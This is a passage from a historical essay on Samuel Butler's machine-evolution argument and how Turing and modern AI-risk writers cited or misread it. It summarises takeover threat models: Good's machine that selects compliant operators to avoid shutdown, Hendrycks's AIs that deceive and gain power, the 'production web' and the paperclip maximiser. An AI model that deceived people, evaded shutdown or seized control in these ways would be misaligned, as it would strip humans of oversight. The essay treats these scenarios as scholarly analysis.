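Whether Butler was joking does not affect whether his argument is sound. Britain's ability to feed its people without steam, for example, depended on its farms, mines and railways.

Butler's intention is still a reason to read him with extra care. He told Darwin that he had made the theory plausible by "distortion & departure from strictly scientific methods", so some of the faults in the argument are probably deliberate, and a step borrowed from the treatise could be one of them.

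Butler's intention matters more when a writer cites him as evidence that a thoughtful man looked at the machines of 1863 and feared for mankind. That evidence is worthless if he was not afraid. Whatever he meant, Butler shows that somebody could state the argument in 1863, but a writer needs another source to show that anyone then believed it.

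## How have Turing and later writers on AI risk used Butler?

In 1879, seven years after *Erewhon*, George Eliot published a short dialogue about machines replacing people, and Butler thought she had copied him. "Shadows of the Coming Race" is the penultimate chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*. The narrator imagines a machine that finds its own materials, repairs its own wear and reproduces "by some process of fission or budding". Once such machines exist, he says, natural selection must "drive men altogether out of the field". His friend Trost replies that "when we cease, they cease", because machines are slaves and need human care.

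Butler's suspicion is understandable, because he had answered Trost's objection in 1872. But anybody who imagines such machines will soon run into that objection, and Eliot's forecast is also harsher than Butler's, because her machines replace people instead of keeping them. Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sees a plainer debt in the chapter's title, which echoes Edward Bulwer Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871). Small reads the chapter as a parody of writing about the future, in which neither friend reasons well. Theophrastus, for instance, describes a process that nobody can know in advance, then states its consequences with confidence.

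### Turing and *Erewhon*

Alan Turing (1912–1954), the mathematician who helped found computer science, read *Erewhon* in his late teens. His mother remembered his "particular fondness" for it and thought it had possibly set him thinking about how to build an intelligent machine. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023), a study of Turing's humour, quotes her recollection.

An opponent cited Butler in the public debate over Turing's work before Turing did. In June 1949 Turing told The Times that he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and eventually compete there on equal terms. A Benedictine monk, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, wrote to the newspaper that even dialectical materialists would have to guard themselves, "like Butler's Erewhonians, against the possible hostility of the machines". In Butler's novel the Erewhonians fear subjection more than hostility,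 but later writers have often remembered them as Trethowan did.

The next year, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing (1950) proposed to test machines by whether they could pass for a person in a typed conversation. The first of the nine entries in his bibliography is the Book of the Machines, chapters 23 to 25 of *Erewhon*, which he dates to 1865 instead of 1872. He never discusses Butler in the text, so readers can't tell from the entry alone what Turing took from Butler.

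The paper comes closest to Butler in its plan for teaching machines. Turing suggests building a simple "child machine" and educating it, a process he compares to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in the structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection. Turing expects the process to be faster than evolution, partly because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to correct it.

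Turing thus states openly that people do the selecting, a point Butler had put into half a sentence. He also writes that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas a watchmaker can open the watch. Butler needed some reason to think that people might lose control over the machines they select, and Turing's remark suggests one, since it is hard to select for a trait that nobody can see.

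Turing mentioned Butler by name in a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". According to the introduction to *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, he gave the lecture on The '51 Society, a BBC radio programme from Manchester on which a panel discussed a guest's presentation.

Turing asked his listeners to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were possible. Intellectuals would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but would probably be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. The machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", Turing concluded, in the way Butler mentions in *Erewhon*.

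Turing kept Butler's conclusion but gave a different reason for it. In *Erewhon*, people fall under the power of machines because they cannot live without them, whereas Turing's machines take control because they think better than people do. Butler also makes his machines mortal in *Darwin among the Machines* and gives them physicians.

### Was Turing joking?

Turing gave another BBC talk that year, "Can Digital Computers Think?", first broadcast on 15 May. He asked where people would be if a machine thought more intelligently than they did. Even if they kept it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this to the possibility that "the pig or the rat" might supersede them. Nobody worries about that, he said, because people have lived with pigs and rats for so long without the animals getting much smarter.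 He thought the danger from machines was much closer, and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

Writers often conflate the lecture and the talk. A 2018 Oxford University Press blog post, *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, treats the citation of *Erewhon* as Turing's signal that his words were ironic, and then says he "added" the pig and the rat. But Turing cited *Erewhon* in the lecture to The '51 Society and mentioned the animals in a different broadcast, the talk on 15 May. Even if the citation signalled irony to the Society's audience, it could not have told listeners to the talk how to take the pig and the rat.

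Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, makes the best-known case that Turing was joking. She argues that Turing, following Butler, "poked fun at the fear of out-of-control AI". She calls this "gentle mockery" but says it had a "serious edge", because Turing seemed almost to welcome a humbling lesson for the human race. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, was more dismissive in 2004, calling such forecasts "comic-strip stuff" (quoted in Gonçalves).

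Some of Proudfoot's evidence is weaker than it looks. She too joins the two broadcasts, so that the words "take control" directly follow the estimate of a thousand years. She also presents Turing's remark about the pig and the rat as a dry answer to newspapers that had protested at his Times interview, although he made it two years later. And she assumes that Butler was ridiculing opponents of the machine age, but Butler told Darwin that he was targeting the misuse of analogy. Turing may still have read *Erewhon* as Proudfoot does.

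Gonçalves agrees that Turing was being ironic but thinks the irony was aimed at intellectuals who would give up independent thought to keep their power. In his view, Turing hoped that machines would outdo such people, turn their work into ordinary "mechanical" work, and so help distribute power. He points out that Turing made much the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951, so it is unlikely to have been a passing joke. Turing's jab at intellectuals afraid for their jobs fits this reading.

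The more hopeful half of Gonçalves's account has less support. He relies partly on a recollection that Turing imagined proud owners repeating the funny things their machines had said that morning, as parents do with a little boy. From this he infers that private individuals, rather than states or large corporations, would own and educate the machines. One anecdote is weak evidence for that, and the inference fits poorly with a lecture in which the machines end up in control.

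Writers on AI risk usually assume Turing meant what he said. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies, cites both of the 1951 broadcasts as warnings.

Turing seems to have treated machine dominance as a plausible forecast, though he found the fear of it funny. He told his BBC audience that the prospect "can give us anxiety", which he would hardly have said if he thought it absurd, but he did not ask anybody to stop or slow down. Near the end of his 1950 paper, he hopes that machines will eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields. Earlier in the paper, he makes fun of people who hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be too dreadful, and calls this the "Heads in the Sand" objection.

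### Butler as a forerunner

Many readers suppose that Frank Herbert named the Butlerian Jihad, a revolt against thinking machines in the backstory of his novel *Dune* (1965), after Samuel Butler. An essay in Sci Phi Journal states this as fact, but the entry it quotes from Herbert's glossary does not mention Butler. The guess is still a good one, since the Erewhonians also fought a war over machines and destroyed them. Herbert's revolt lasted 93 years, and its chief commandment forbade making a machine "in the likeness of a human mind". That ban was narrower than the Erewhonian one, which also covered simple machines such as the washerwoman's mangle.

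George Dyson, a historian of technology, took the title of his book *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997) from Butler's letter. He mainly takes from Butler the idea of machines as an evolving form of life. He extends this idea to computer networks, where he expects intelligence to emerge without anyone designing it as a whole. The book has also introduced new readers to the letter. The blog Rough Type reposted the letter in full, with the date 1865, and its writer had previously known it mainly from Dyson's quotations.

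In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), puts Butler first in a timeline of ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. His entry for 1863 reads "Machine intelligence as an existential risk to humanity" and adds that Butler recommended relinquishment. He then quotes Butler's letter but omits everything between the sentence in which people become "the inferior race" and the one in which machines hold "the real supremacy". The omitted text includes Butler's description of life under the machines, with his remark that man will "continue to exist, nay even to improve".

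An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Butler predicted that humans would survive but permanently lose that control, so Muehlhauser's label is defensible. However, a reader who sees only Muehlhauser's extract could easily think that Butler expected the machines to wipe people out.

The timeline also leaves out Turing's mention of *Erewhon*, because Muehlhauser ends his quotation from Turing's lecture just before it, at "take control". When a reader asked what the history was for, Muehlhauser replied that, among other things, it could show how often people independently come to conclusions about AI risk. The omission matters for that purpose because Turing had known *Erewhon* since his youth, so the entries for 1863 and 1951 are not independent. Butler also called the theory absurd, so he probably had not come to such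 a conclusion himself.

Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, group the letter with *Frankenstein* and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as echoes of people's old fear of "creations turning against them". This is a misreading, because Butler's machines never turn against anybody and only Cellarius is hostile in the letter.

Burden and his co-authors then call the alignment problem a refinement of these old concerns. (An AI system is aligned if it behaves according to the values of some person or group.) This also fits Butler badly, because the machines in his letter have the contentment of "a spirit that knows no wants", so the question of whether they want the right things does not come up.

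Critch and Russell write that authors such as Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920 first recognised the risk "in fiction", though Butler's 1863 piece was a letter to a newspaper. The pairing with Čapek is also odd, because the robots in his play *R.U.R.* destroy the human race, whereas Butler argued that machines would come to dominate it.

These short citations omit the satire and the rival treatise that treats machines as limbs. Stuart Russell, the second author of *TASRA*, had given a much fuller account in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He recounts the civil war over machines, quotes the anti-machine treatise on gradual subjection, reports the reply that machines are limbs, and observes that Butler seems to be of two minds.

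### Competition without the kindness

The modern arguments closest to Butler's are about competition. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argues that rivalry among companies and armed forces will favour AI systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. Buyers normally select machines that serve them, which is a difficulty for this argument, as it was for Butler's example of watches. Hendrycks answers that competitors under pressure cannot be so choosy. A company may adopt a system it does not fully trust because its rivals already have, much as Ash had to buy the loom.

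Critch and Russell mention Butler in only one sentence, but they also tell a story that resembles the Book of the Machines. In their story, software companies sell programs that help managers and later replace them. Firms that try to keep human workers cannot match the prices of automated rivals, and nearly all of them automate or close. Life improves in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay.

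Automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing then begin to trade mostly with one another. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. By the time people are sure the web is against their interests, they depend on it for their basic needs and cannot stop it. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

The authors compare this dependence to that of certain ants that feed on acacia trees. The ants lose the ability to digest anything else and end up "enslaved" to protecting the trees. As a real example of harm that nobody chose, the authors cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and cut more than a trillion dollars from the value of the US stock market within minutes. People could step in and reverse the damage, which the characters in the story can no longer do.

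The story also removes Cellarius's reason for expecting kindness, because its production web can feed and reproduce itself without people. Critch and Russell only need the companies to be indifferent to people, not hostile. Their story can't show how likely this is, and it depends on owners, courts and governments all failing for years, but it does fix the weakest part of Butler's prediction.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument from companies to culture and the state. These institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that the institutions will stop serving people as AI replaces both. They say their concern is the same as the handover of control that Critch and Russell describe. They also quote Critch's later estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede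 the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Like Butler, these writers expect dependence on machines to grow by small steps that look harmless, but they don't share his expectation that the machines will keep people well.

Other modern arguments have no counterpart in Butler. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener worried whether "the purpose put into the machine" would match what people really wanted. Burden and his co-authors illustrate the problem with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligent system that is assigned to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the whole Earth into a paperclip factory. Such a machine is dangerous because it pursues its goal too well. Butler's engines have no goals of their own, and his argument doesn't require them to have any.

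The statistician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one. Butler describes no such intelligence explosion. He noticed that machines make machines, but in *Erewhon* people still think of the improvements.

| | Why people lose control | Do the machines still need people? | What happens to people |
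|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 and 1872 | Dependence and competition | Yes | They live on like domestic animals |
| Turing's 1951 lecture | Machines think better | He does not say | They try to keep up with the machines |
| Critch and Russell's production web | Dependence and competition | No, once it supplies itself | They may die out as resources run short |
| Bostrom's paperclip maker | A superior machine has a badly chosen goal | No | They become raw material |

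Turing's suggestion of turning off the power shows the difference most clearly. In a 1970 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good answered that a very intelligent machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. In Butler's argument, people leave the engines running because they would starve otherwise, so the engines do not have to outwit anyone.

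Butler considered the evolution of machines over much longer periods than Turing did. The treatise-writer in *Erewhon* wonders how machines will reproduce in twenty thousand or a hundred thousand years, whereas Turing expected in 1951 that if machines surpassed us, they would do so within a thousand. Writing as Cellarius, Butler was also confident that the breeding of machines would remain "always in our hands", but AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that build them.
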